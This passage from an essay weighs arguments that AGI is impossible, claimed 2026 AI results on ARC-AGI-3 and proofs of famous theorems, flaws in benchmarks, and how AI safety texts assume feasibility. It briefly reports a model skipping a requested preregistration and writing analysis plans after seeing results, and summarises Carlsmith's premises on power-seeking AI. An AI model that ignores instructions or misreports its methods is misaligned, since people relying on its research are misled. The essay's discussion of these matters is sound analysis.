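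Now suppose that Ingenia does have a fast learning method. Anyone could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Give the method the labelled strings, as if the strings were situations and the labels were human behaviours. Set K equal to k.
2. Test the resulting program on new strings and count how many labels it gets right.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats guessing, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

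In the "perfect" case a good program exists, so the method must have probability δ of finding one that beats guessing. If δ is 1%, the chance of failing 500 times in a row is about 0.7%. In the "chance" case no program of the permitted size can do noticeably better than guessing, so the method can't return one that does. The procedure therefore quickly gives the right answer with high probability. This contradicts Hirahara's result, so the fast learning method can't exist. The group calls this the Ingenia Theorem.

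### What the group concludes from it

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that looks human in casual use. They argue that such systems will be wrong in exponentially many situations, however much they improve. They extend this conclusion to language, reasoning and perception, because each must handle an unlimited range of situations. In their view, engineers also could not build these abilities separately and combine them, because that would be a tractable way to produce the whole, which their proof is meant to rule out.

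The group says this fits what we observe, because AI systems that seem human often turn out not to be when researchers test them rigorously. But we would expect an immature technology to make mistakes whether or not a theorem ruled out its success, so these failures are weak evidence. The group also says that anyone who thinks their AI is very human-like isn't testing it critically enough. That may be good advice, but it leaves unclear what test result would count against the group's claim.

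Their argument against the claim that AGI is inevitable is stronger. They argue that anyone who says a search is bound to succeed needs a tractable procedure that provably finds the target. That is a reasonable demand to make of someone who claims certainty, but too much to ask of someone like Hassabis, who can forecast AGI for 2028 or 2029 without claiming to have proved anything.

### Guerzhoy's objection

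Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the group proved something different from what they claimed, because they give D two meanings. When they introduce Ingenia, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution from which a computer can efficiently draw samples.

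The switch happens in the first step of the procedure above. Ingenia's method is supposed to work on examples of what humans do, but in the proof it is given labelled strings that may have nothing to do with humans. A method that learns human behaviour very well could fail on these strings, and there would be no contradiction. The proof holds only if the method works for every distribution, which the appendix to the group's paper assumes.

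With that assumption, the proof can work, but it then shows that no fast method can learn every pattern that a short, efficient program could produce. Since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984, computer scientists have known that some such patterns can't be learned. Preece's proof about electric light also needed a premise he didn't defend, though his was about equipment rather than data.

Guerzhoy shows that something must be wrong with the proof by replacing "AGI" in it with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, because the only thing it requires of D is that a computer can sample from it efficiently. The proof would then show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, yet researchers trained a neural network to do it well in 2012. Someone could reply that they solved an intractable problem by luck, so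 Guerzhoy adds a task that is certainly easy to learn, telling dark images from bright ones by their average brightness. The same substitution would "prove" that learning this is intractable too.

The group also claims that their result is a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because they made everything easier for Ingenia. They did make much of it easier, but they also required the learning method to cope with every distribution, which real engineers don't need. A problem that is easier in some ways and harder in another doesn't give a lower bound.

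### Hard in general, easy in particular

Guerzhoy compares the mistake to one someone could make about satisfiability, or SAT. The task in a SAT problem is to find out whether a set of variables can each be assigned true or false so that a list of conditions is all met. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ possible assignments, which is too many to check one by one.

If each condition offers three options, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most experts think none exists. The problem is easy if each condition offers only two options. "x or y" means that if either is false, the other must be true, so each condition becomes two if-then rules that a computer can follow.

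Take these three conditions:

- x or y
- not x, or y
- not y, or z

The first condition makes y true if x is false, and the second makes y true if x is true, so y must be true. The third condition then makes z true. Adding "not y, or not z" would also require z to be false, so no assignment could meet all four conditions. With 100 variables, there are at most 19,800 different conditions that link two of them, and a computer can follow all the resulting rules in a fraction of a second.

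With three options, ruling one out still leaves two to choose between, and the choices can multiply. Even so, many individual problems of this kind are easy. Software engineers routinely solve some with thousands of variables, because practical problems often have a structure that a program can exploit.

So even though SAT is hard in general, a given SAT problem may not be, and someone would have to examine its structure to find out. Human behaviour also has a lot of structure. A person playing chess almost always follows the rules, and a person writing English rarely produces random strings of letters. Guerzhoy argues that van Rooij's group hasn't ruled out that this structure makes human behaviour easy to learn, though he doesn't claim that it does.

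A single problem can't be intractable in this sense, since a program could have the answer written into it. Intractability is about how fast the computation needed grows over an infinite family of problems. The group gets such a family by letting n increase, but they don't specify what human behaviour would look like at each value of n.

*10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, goes further than Guerzhoy and claims that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI, describing its results as mostly about deterministic and fully general solutions. The objection about generality applies to the Ingenia Theorem, but the one about determinism doesn't, because the theorem rules out even randomized methods that usually fail. Complexity can also matter a great deal in practice, as in online banking, which relies on codes that would take far too long to break.

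### Could someone repair the proof?

Guerzhoy thinks someone could conceivably prove a similar result about real human behaviour, but he sees serious barriers. The most basic is that "human-like" would need a mathematical definition. A reduction has to turn every instance of a hard problem into an instance of learning from humans, and nobody can check that it does without knowing exactly which distributions count as human.

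One possible reply is that human behaviour is varied enough to be almost arbitrary. Guerzhoy says a proof of this would be very interesting, but van Rooij's group doesn't provide one. He also thinks they overstate the importance of requiring that a computer can sample from D efficiently. The requirement rules out some distributions but still allows countless others that no human would produce.

Another approach would be to look for human behaviour that is provably hard to learn. For example, a person with enough time and paper could follow an algorithm to compute a cryptographic hash, a scrambled summary of a message that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. A learner that saw only the messages and their hashes would probably never discover the rule.

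But people don't learn such rules from examples of inputs and outputs either. They read instructions and write down intermediate steps. If the training data include those, the task may become much easier, and Guerzhoy points out that the data might even contain a program for the algorithm. Deliberately leaving out the useful information can make anything unlearnable. For instance, nobody can learn to predict messages that a person has encrypted with a secret list of random digits, but this limitation doesn't matter for AGI. To repair the proof this way, someone would have to find a part of human behaviour that is both unlearnable and worth learning.

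The last barrier is inductive bias, the tendency of a learning system to find some patterns more easily than others. No system does best on every possible problem, but a system can be well suited to a particular kind. Convolutional neural networks, the type that succeeded on ImageNet, detect the same small features everywhere in a picture. A network that has learned to detect an ear in one corner can detect one in another corner without learning it again. This bias helps with photographs but would not help with random dots.

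Neerlandistiek (2024), an online journal of Dutch language and literature, reports a talk in which van Rooij presented the theorem as showing that learning a model of human cognition is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This wording is more careful than the paper's abstract. It is also compatible with Guerzhoy's point, because people who design learning systems routinely build in extra assumptions. Guerzhoy acknowledges that people may never find the right assumptions for AGI, but says nobody has proved that they won't.

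### An argument from our own existence

In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) adds a more general argument against claims of intractability. Physical processes on Earth produced organisms that use human-level language. He argues that if producing such organisms is intractable, then either the standard assumption about hard problems is false or an exponentially unlikely event happened here, and he would rather doubt the assumption.

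This choice leaves out the possibility that a problem is intractable in general but manageable in a particular case, as Guerzhoy pointed out about SAT. Evolution had to succeed only once, and it had hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of animals in which to do so. We also can't dismiss the unlikely event as easily as he suggests because, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, our own existence doesn't by itself show how likely intelligence was to evolve.

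Children are a better counterexample to van Rooij's conclusion, though not to the theorem. They learn to behave like humans within a few years, from far fewer examples than Ingenia could collect. The group could reply that this is largely because children start with a human brain. That is probably true, but it means that a system with the right starting point can learn human behaviour. The remaining question is whether engineers can find a suitable starting point for a machine.

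### Whether the group has answered

Guerzhoy lists a version of his rebuttal as published in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which also published the original paper. Van Rooij's group doesn't appear to have published a direct reply. In a 2026 article about combining psychology with AI, van Rooij and Olivia Guest still present the theorem as established. They write that the Sun will die out before anyone creates AGI through machine learning, and they don't discuss Guerzhoy's objection in the main text.

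Much of that article is about a different question, whether an AI system can explain how the mind works. In a news item from Radboud University, the researchers compare AI models to tide tables, which people used to predict the tides long before they understood them. This is a good reason not to treat a language model as a theory of the mind, but not a reason to think AGI is impossible, because a machine could do what people do without explaining how they do it.

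### What is left of the theorem

The theorem does show that some tasks can't be learned from any realistic number of examples, although some people assume that a learning system will master any task if it gets enough of them. Guerzhoy accepts this. He doesn't claim that AGI is achievable, and he agrees with van Rooij's group that nobody has proved it to be inevitable.

Even a repaired theorem would be limited in scope. The group says that Ingenia can use any method, but Ingenia's only information about humans is a set of examples of their behaviour. Someone who copied the wiring of a brain, programmed some abilities by hand, or built a robot that learns by trial and error would have another source of information.

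An AGI also doesn't need to behave like a human. In Ingenia's problem, a response succeeds only if a human might have given it, so a brilliant answer that no human would think of counts as a failure, though most definitions of AGI would count it as a success. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Chess is far more orderly than life, but AlphaZero shows that a program can match humans without imitating them.

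Someone might still prove that AGI is hard to build by any method. *Computation complexity of AGI design*, another forum post, conjectures something close to this. It treats AGI design as a search for the program of a given length that scores highest on a mathematical measure of intelligence, and the conjecture is that the difficulty of this search grows exponentially with the program's length. But the post acknowledges that we don't necessarily need the best program, and finding one that is good enough could be much easier.

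## What the AI systems of 2026 show

In September 2026, two leading figures in the industry said or suggested that AGI already existed, which would settle the question of whether it is possible. OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra, a language model that can also operate a computer. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. A few days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

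Their companies stand to gain if people believe this. Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, and Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* reports that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Huang had also used the term loosely earlier in 2026. According to R&D World, he said AGI already existed, by which he meant an AI agent that could create an app briefly worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Around the same time, Brockman thought he was "70 to 80% there". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", while suggesting it is "sort of" here, or at least close.

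### Which tests Astra took

The AGI Society, which promotes research on AGI, responded within days by comparing Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed since Turing's time. None of these tests is generally accepted, and most have no pass mark. The table shows some of the results, many of which come from OpenAI itself.

| Test | What it involves | Astra's result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learning unfamiliar games | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up |
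| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks done by typing commands | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions, with tools allowed | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Automating business tasks | 41.4% |
| Turing's imitation game | Passing as human in conversation | Evidence only from earlier GPT models |
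| Lovelace Test | Creating something its designers can't account for | Evidence only from earlier GPT models |
| GDPval | Work tasks from many industries | None reported by OpenAI |
| Wozniak's coffee test | Making coffee in a stranger's home | Can't take it without a robot |

Astra scored close to full marks on only the first two, and on the first in only one set-up. It failed more than half of the business automation tasks. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage devised a test that does have a pass mark. It has ten very different tasks, and they would count success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Marcus pointed to these criteria in his response to Huang.

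OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, and OpenAI created GDPval to measure how well AI does such work. Without a GDPval score, it's unclear whether Astra meets the company's own standard, as EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) observes.

Other evidence about useful work is mixed. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra did better than its predecessor at long knowledge-work tasks in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. It did worse on a benchmark weighted towards economically valuable tasks, at banking support, and at reasoning over long texts. OpenAI later tested Astra on everyday errands such as meal planning, using tasks and marking criteria written by users. HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* reports that Astra scored 80%, compared with 49.3% for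 a model from December 2025.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

Much of the excitement about Astra was over ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games made by the ARC Prize Foundation. Players get no instructions and have to work out the controls, the goal and how to reach it by trial and error. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says humans can solve all the games.

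Memorised answers help little because each game has its own rules, and the official scores come from games outside the set that anyone can play online. A model could still benefit from practising on similar games, so a high score doesn't show that it can learn every kind of task.

ARC Prize set a human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. A model's score depends on how its number of actions compares with this baseline, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that the model won 60% of the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

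AI systems initially scored near zero on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. In July, Anthropic's newest model set a record of 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Astra scored more than twice that in September.

### Why Astra has two scores

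The two scores came from different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls the model's input, memory and access to tools.

ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. The model can write notes for itself, but it loses the private reasoning behind its earlier moves. When OpenAI investigated Sol's poor results in July, it found that Sol had to work out each game from scratch after every action. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters.

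OpenAI changed both settings, letting Sol keep its reasoning and replacing the deleted moves with a summary. Sol then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize's second harness, the Provider Adapter, lets a model use memory features like these. With it, Astra's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%, and the cost of the run fell from $26,000 to about $19,000. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% using the adapter, far more than it scored at maximum effort without the adapter.

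IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes two ways an intelligence test can mislead. A test taker may look clever by taking a shortcut, like Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's body language. A capable test taker may also do badly because the procedure is unfamiliar. Astra's lower score looks partly like the second kind of error. A person playing these games remembers why they made their last move, so it seems unfair to take that memory away from a model that normally has it.

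ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only its own notes. This is reasonable, since deciding what to write down is a useful skill. But Astra's higher score, 99.9%, is a better guide to what it can do in normal use, while its lower score, 62.7%, is better for comparing it with other models. TNW points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Sol's score should instead be compared with Astra's 62.7%.

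Memory settings don't explain all of Astra's success, since Sol scored only 38.3% with similar ones. But a good harness can greatly improve a model's results. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level with a harness that Nvidia built.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had wrongly expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game.

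### Why ARC Prize doesn't call this AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score wouldn't prove a system had this ability. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result, unlike in much of life. On OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page, ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt called the model "a meaningful step change", but his colleague Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

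Other companies soon caught up. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Some other new models still do very badly. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.42% in October, although it got 89% on the first ARC-AGI benchmark, which isn't interactive. So a system can be good at ARC Prize's older puzzles and still be almost unable to learn a new game by playing it.

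### Can benchmark scores be trusted?

Landgrebe and Smith argue that rising benchmark scores are poor evidence of general ability because many of the tests are flawed. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which leading systems scored nearly 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on it after auditing 138 problems that a strong model had often failed. At least 59.4% of these had serious flaws, and models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

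These two findings affect scores in opposite ways. Having seen the answers raises a model's score, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which lowers it. OpenAI found flawed tests in 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited, or 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. If all 82 rejected correct solutions, a perfect programmer would have scored only about 84%. We can't assume that the remaining problems are equally flawed, because OpenAI audited ones that a model had trouble with.

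A newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, includes code that isn't public. When it was released, leading models scored about 23% on it, while similar models scored over 70% on the older benchmark. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the new problems are also longer and harder, so memorisation explains only part of the drop.

They give other examples:

- In one experiment, researchers hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions. Some commercial models could guess what it was, which is hard to explain unless they had seen the questions before.
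- On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result.
- AI systems that mark other systems' answers tend to prefer longer ones, and citations and formatting can sway them even when these don't make an answer more correct.

These are good reasons to distrust a single score. Landgrebe and Smith accept that these reasons aren't evidence that AGI is impossible, because a flawed test doesn't show that a system lacks the ability being tested.

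However, they also predict that tests with constantly renewed, unseen material will show that machines can't cope with anything absent from their training. ARC-AGI-3 is an obvious test of this prediction, but they don't discuss Astra's result, which came out a month before their paper. They could reply that the games are too orderly to count, since their argument is about environments that keep changing. That reply would be consistent with their theory, but it would also mean that unseen material alone doesn't stop a machine, which weakens the prediction as stated.

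### Mathematics that nobody could have memorised

Contamination is an even less likely explanation when an AI system solves a previously unsolved problem. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids and carries a $1 million Millennium Prize. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) calls this "an incredible accomplishment" and notes that OpenAI wrote out the whole result in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

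The AGI Society points out that the proof isn't direct evidence about Astra, because a more capable internal model produced it and Astra only helped to translate it into Lean and check it. Combining the best results of several systems can make it look as if one system can do everything.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 claim about a function that describes how prime numbers are distributed. He developed the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The Lean version ran to about 17 million lines, too many for anyone to read, but two organisations that support work in Lean certified it within a day.

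Such a certificate could be wrong if the checking software has a bug. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that the organisations therefore used several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. The code could also prove something slightly different from the Riemann hypothesis. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two more tools confirmed that the code's statement of the hypothesis matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Eisenstadt and Metz, in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, that he had verified the proof on his own computer.

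Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted after the announcement that no human yet fully understood the proof.

It's less clear how much credit Claude deserves. Alpöge says he steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then outpaced him and used mathematics he hadn't mastered. In Mint's *Claude solves mathematical problem that remained unsolved for 160 years*, Steven Strogatz of Cornell University compares the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". Under a definition of AGI that requires a system to work by itself, this might not count as a success.

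The proof is excellent evidence of high ability but weaker evidence of generality, which Musser treats as a separate dimension. Mathematics also differs from most work in that a computer can check a proof automatically, so a system can test an enormous number of ideas.

### Work that is harder to check

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tried a wider range of work with Claude Fable 5.2. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he defines AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at most of the intellectual work people can do on a computer. He deliberately leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most whole jobs.

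Mollick asked Fable to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console. It read the code of the apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to use the lights, knob and joystick, and wrote six games. He says it got this right on the first try, with no public instructions to follow.

Fable did less well when the task needed judgement. He asked it to make a fun version of a famously difficult literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a children's game about ringing bells. Fable fixed such problems within minutes when he complained, but it never detected them on its own.

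Mollick also asked Fable for original research. Fable estimated that when Colorado cut the fee for registering a company from $50 to $1, registrations rose by about 17%, but several later measures of business activity did not rise comparably. Mollick thought the study was better than he would expect from second-year PhD students, but he considers the paper unpublishable as it stands. It is 182 pages long because Fable responded to every criticism by adding another analysis and never cut anything. Mollick had also asked Fable to preregister the study, but it didn't, and it wrote some of its analysis plans after seeing earlier results. No human has fully checked the findings.

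Fable screened 22 business ideas and read the public agendas of 201 local governments, then proposed a service that would tell equipment sellers about planned parks and water projects. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had done this. He stopped the experiment before any customers could pay, partly because he worried that Fable would take their money without giving them a good service. The experiment therefore showed that Fable could plan a business, but not whether it could run one.

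He concludes that Fable is "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". "Jagged" commonly describes AI systems that are superhuman at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others. This was one person's trial, with early access to the model, of tasks he chose himself, so we can't infer from it how often Fable succeeds. Progress is also uneven between releases. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz judges GPT-6.2 more intelligent than its predecessors but worse in many of the ways that make a model useful.

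AI systems are further behind in physical work. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that a Google system sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. That's impressive for a robot in a real factory, but it means about 40 failures in every 1,000 attempts, and sorting is only a small part of factory work.

Two days after the Riemann announcement, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, whereas most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that LeCun also thinks robots still can't match what an eight-year-old does without training. These examples are a good answer to Musk, but they don't show that AI fails to meet a definition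 like Mollick's, which excludes physical work.

### What a partial version tells us

A working system is better evidence about AGI than any historical comparison with fire or electric light. If a machine has learned an unfamiliar game or helped to prove a famous theorem, that shows directly that machines can do so. It is harder to judge how far such successes are from general intelligence, because the answer depends on how general intelligence is defined.

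Under Mollick's definition, the gap is fairly small. He says the systems need better taste and need to notice when their own work has gone wrong. Under OpenAI's charter, nobody can say how big the gap is without better evidence about paid work. If AGI has to do physical jobs as well, the gap is much larger. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that no definition is stable enough to judge Astra against. That's a good objection to announcing that AGI has arrived, but anyone can still choose a definition, state it and check the evidence.

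These successes also count somewhat against the impossibility arguments. Landgrebe and Smith say that the only way to build an AGI is to emulate the human brain and nervous system. Astra doesn't do that, so each new task it learns is one that doesn't require emulation. They can still say that the remaining tasks do, but then they need to explain how those tasks differ. Van Rooij's group expects the AI systems of the next few decades to be "decoys" that only look human. A computer-checked proof is correct whoever or whatever wrote it, so it isn't a decoy. But it doesn't contradict van Rooij's theorem, which is only about imitating humans.

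Marcus's doubts are about present methods. In a talk in October 2025, he said that AI systems improving with more data and computing power is only an observed pattern. He compared it to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which he says ran out. He thought OpenAI's GPT-5 was "just okay" after years of promises. He sees large language models as imitators that often fail on kinds of things they weren't trained on.

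ARC-AGI-3 scores jumped after this talk. The jump is evidence against the idea that progress had stalled, and it weakens the claim about unfamiliar problems, but it doesn't show that scale caused the improvement. Marcus wants systems that combine different kinds of parts, and some AI systems may already be moving in that direction. When ARC Prize let Astra write and run code in a third harness, Astra built its own tools for the maze game, including a route finder and a program to predict the patrols. A neural network that writes conventional programs and relies on them is fairly close to the hybrid he recommends. So AGI could be achievable even if he is right that scaling alone won't produce it.

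Sceptics also differ in how testable their doubts are. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he would eat his hat if Astra didn't fail at some trivial things an eight-year-old can do. He may well be right, but someone could probably find such a failure in a system that did nearly everything else better than people, so this would be a strict standard for AGI. LeCun's driving example is more useful because it specifies a task and an amount of practice. A system that learned to drive anywhere after 20 hours would meet his challenge, and Astra's scores on games with fixed rules don't measure how close anyone is to building one.

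## Why AI safety writing often assumes AGI

The sceptic's last charge is that AI safety researchers presuppose AGI when they should first establish that someone can build it. Readers can check this against what the researchers wrote. Six well-known texts from 1965 to 2026 make a reasonable sample, though they are probably more carefully written than the average forum post.

### What six texts say about feasibility

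I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, wrote the oldest of the six, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then design an even better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

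That reasoning is about what would follow from the first machine, but Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. He spent much of the paper on how networks of artificial neurons might make it possible. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) recount in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that in 1970 he predicted a machine of human ability for 1993, give or take ten years, by projecting how electronic parts would shrink towards the scale of the brain. Good thus argued that such a machine was feasible, but he was wrong about the date.

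Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is mostly about what a superintelligent machine would do and whether people could control it. The opening chapters, which cover feasibility, report surveys in which researchers' combined median date for human-level machine intelligence was 2040. They also describe five routes to superintelligence, including AI, brain emulation and improvements to human brains. Bostrom thinks having several routes makes it more likely that one of them works.

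Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, point to an earlier paper in which Bostrom called superintelligence likely to be feasible but said nobody could guarantee this in advance. They suspect that a belief in the direction of history still influences his later book. Even if they are right, Bostrom argued for his starting point.

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is the clearest counterexample to the charge, because its first premise is feasibility and it gives that premise a probability. The argument is about systems that plan, understand how gaining power would help their plans, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. Its six premises are listed below in slightly simplified form, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

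1. By 2070, people will be able to build such systems at an affordable cost: 65%.
2. They will have strong incentives to do so: 80%.
3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use: 40%.
4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage: 65%.
5. This will grow until nearly all humans have permanently lost power: 40%.
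6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential: 95%.

Multiplying these gives about 5%, though Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in 2022. If a sceptic replaced the 65% with 1% and kept the rest, the product would fall from 5% to about 0.08%, so Carlsmith's format lets readers see how much the estimate depends on feasibility.

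However, he defends the 65% in less than a page, and a sceptic could fairly ask for more. He cites a forecast based on computing power, a forecasting website and a survey of researchers, and says that going below 10% would seem "weirdly confident". His premise also requires less than AGI. A system could be superhuman at strategy and persuasion while failing at many other things people do, so proving AGI impossible wouldn't necessarily rule out such a system.

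Shah and his co-authors, who wrote their paper at Google DeepMind, list their assumptions openly. They assume that:

- companies will go on developing AI by roughly the present approach
- AI won't stop improving when it matches the most capable humans
- the arrival date of very capable AI is uncertain, but 2030 is plausible
- AI may speed up research into AI
- capabilities won't leap ahead without a matching increase in computing power or research effort

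They defend each one. For the second, they cite tasks on which AI already beats every human. The best chess program in 2024 was rated 3643, while the highest rating any human has reached is 2882. With that gap, the program should score almost 99% against that player. They also looked for a principled reason why progress would stop at the human level and didn't find one, though they call this evidence "somewhat anecdotal".

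That search isn't a reply to Landgrebe and Smith or van Rooij's group, who think progress will stop well below the human level. Shah and colleagues argue that AI will get that far because more computing power, more data and better algorithms have produced more capable systems, and they expect these trends to continue until about 2030. They add that if the present approach "hits a wall", much of their research will matter less, but the danger will shrink too. If a different approach replaces it, they say, many of their plans will no longer be appropriate.

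The main claim of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is conditional, as the title suggests. They argue early in the book that machines can surpass human intelligence, partly because computer hardware is much faster than neurons and because people can copy programs but not brains. They don't predict a date for AGI or give a probability that it is feasible, but they treat its feasibility as close to certain. Of the six texts, theirs therefore comes closest to what the sceptic describes, although they do give reasons for their view.

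*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of the six, hardly depends on assuming AGI. It is mainly about general-purpose AI systems, which can do many kinds of task and already exist. It treats progress up to 2030 as an open question, with scenarios in which progress slows, continues or accelerates. The people named on it include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned of catastrophe, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a normal technology.

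So none of the six takes AGI for granted, although the amount of argument ranges from several chapters to less than a page. The charge is fairer against shorter, more public statements. In May 2023 Hinton and many other experts signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It was one sentence long, which left no room to argue that the technology is feasible. Less than two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, cited the warning when he proposed international measures on AI. Fisher and Severini use this episode to show how the question of whether AGI will transform society gets overlooked, even though it comes before whether the change will be good or bad.

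### Reasons to start from the assumption

Much safety research asks what would happen if someone built AGI. This is a legitimate question however unlikely AGI is, because the probability affects how important the answer is but not whether it's correct. Similarly, an engineer can work out whether a bridge would survive a magnitude-8 earthquake without predicting one. Someone who thinks AGI is impossible can agree with every step of Good's argument about an intelligence explosion and still not worry.

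A second reason is that companies are trying to build AGI. AISafety.info, a website that publishes introductions to AI safety, begins its case for human-level AI by noting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all explicitly aim for AGI. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the US Congress that people in policy often treat talk of AGI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy, while the scientists and engineers at the big companies take the goal entirely seriously.

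Sincere effort and large budgets make success more likely if AGI is achievable, but they aren't evidence that it is. Alchemists were often sincere, and some had royal patrons, but they failed to turn lead into gold. Companies' plans to build AGI do make it more dangerous to be wrong about whether it is possible. If nobody were trying to build it, it would be safer to leave that question until later.

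AISafety.info also gives reasons to think AGI is possible. It says that AI went from high-school to PhD-level answers in science and mathematics within a few years, that there is no clear qualitative gap between present AI and the human level, and that several prominent researchers expect AGI within decades or sooner. One reader objected that an exam that shows high intelligence in a person may not show it in a machine, since computers have played chess at grandmaster level since the 1990s without being AGI. This is a good objection to the exam scores, but it is weaker against results on unfamiliar games and unsolved mathematics.

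The last reason is precaution. Shah and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which researchers have to prepare for the most severe harms before they have clear evidence that AI will be capable of causing them, because preparing after the harm happens would be too late. Szilard faced the same dilemma when he asked physicists to keep their results secret before anyone had measured a chain reaction.

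### What the experts were asked

Safety writers often support the assumption by pointing out that most experts share it. Three polls are especially relevant.

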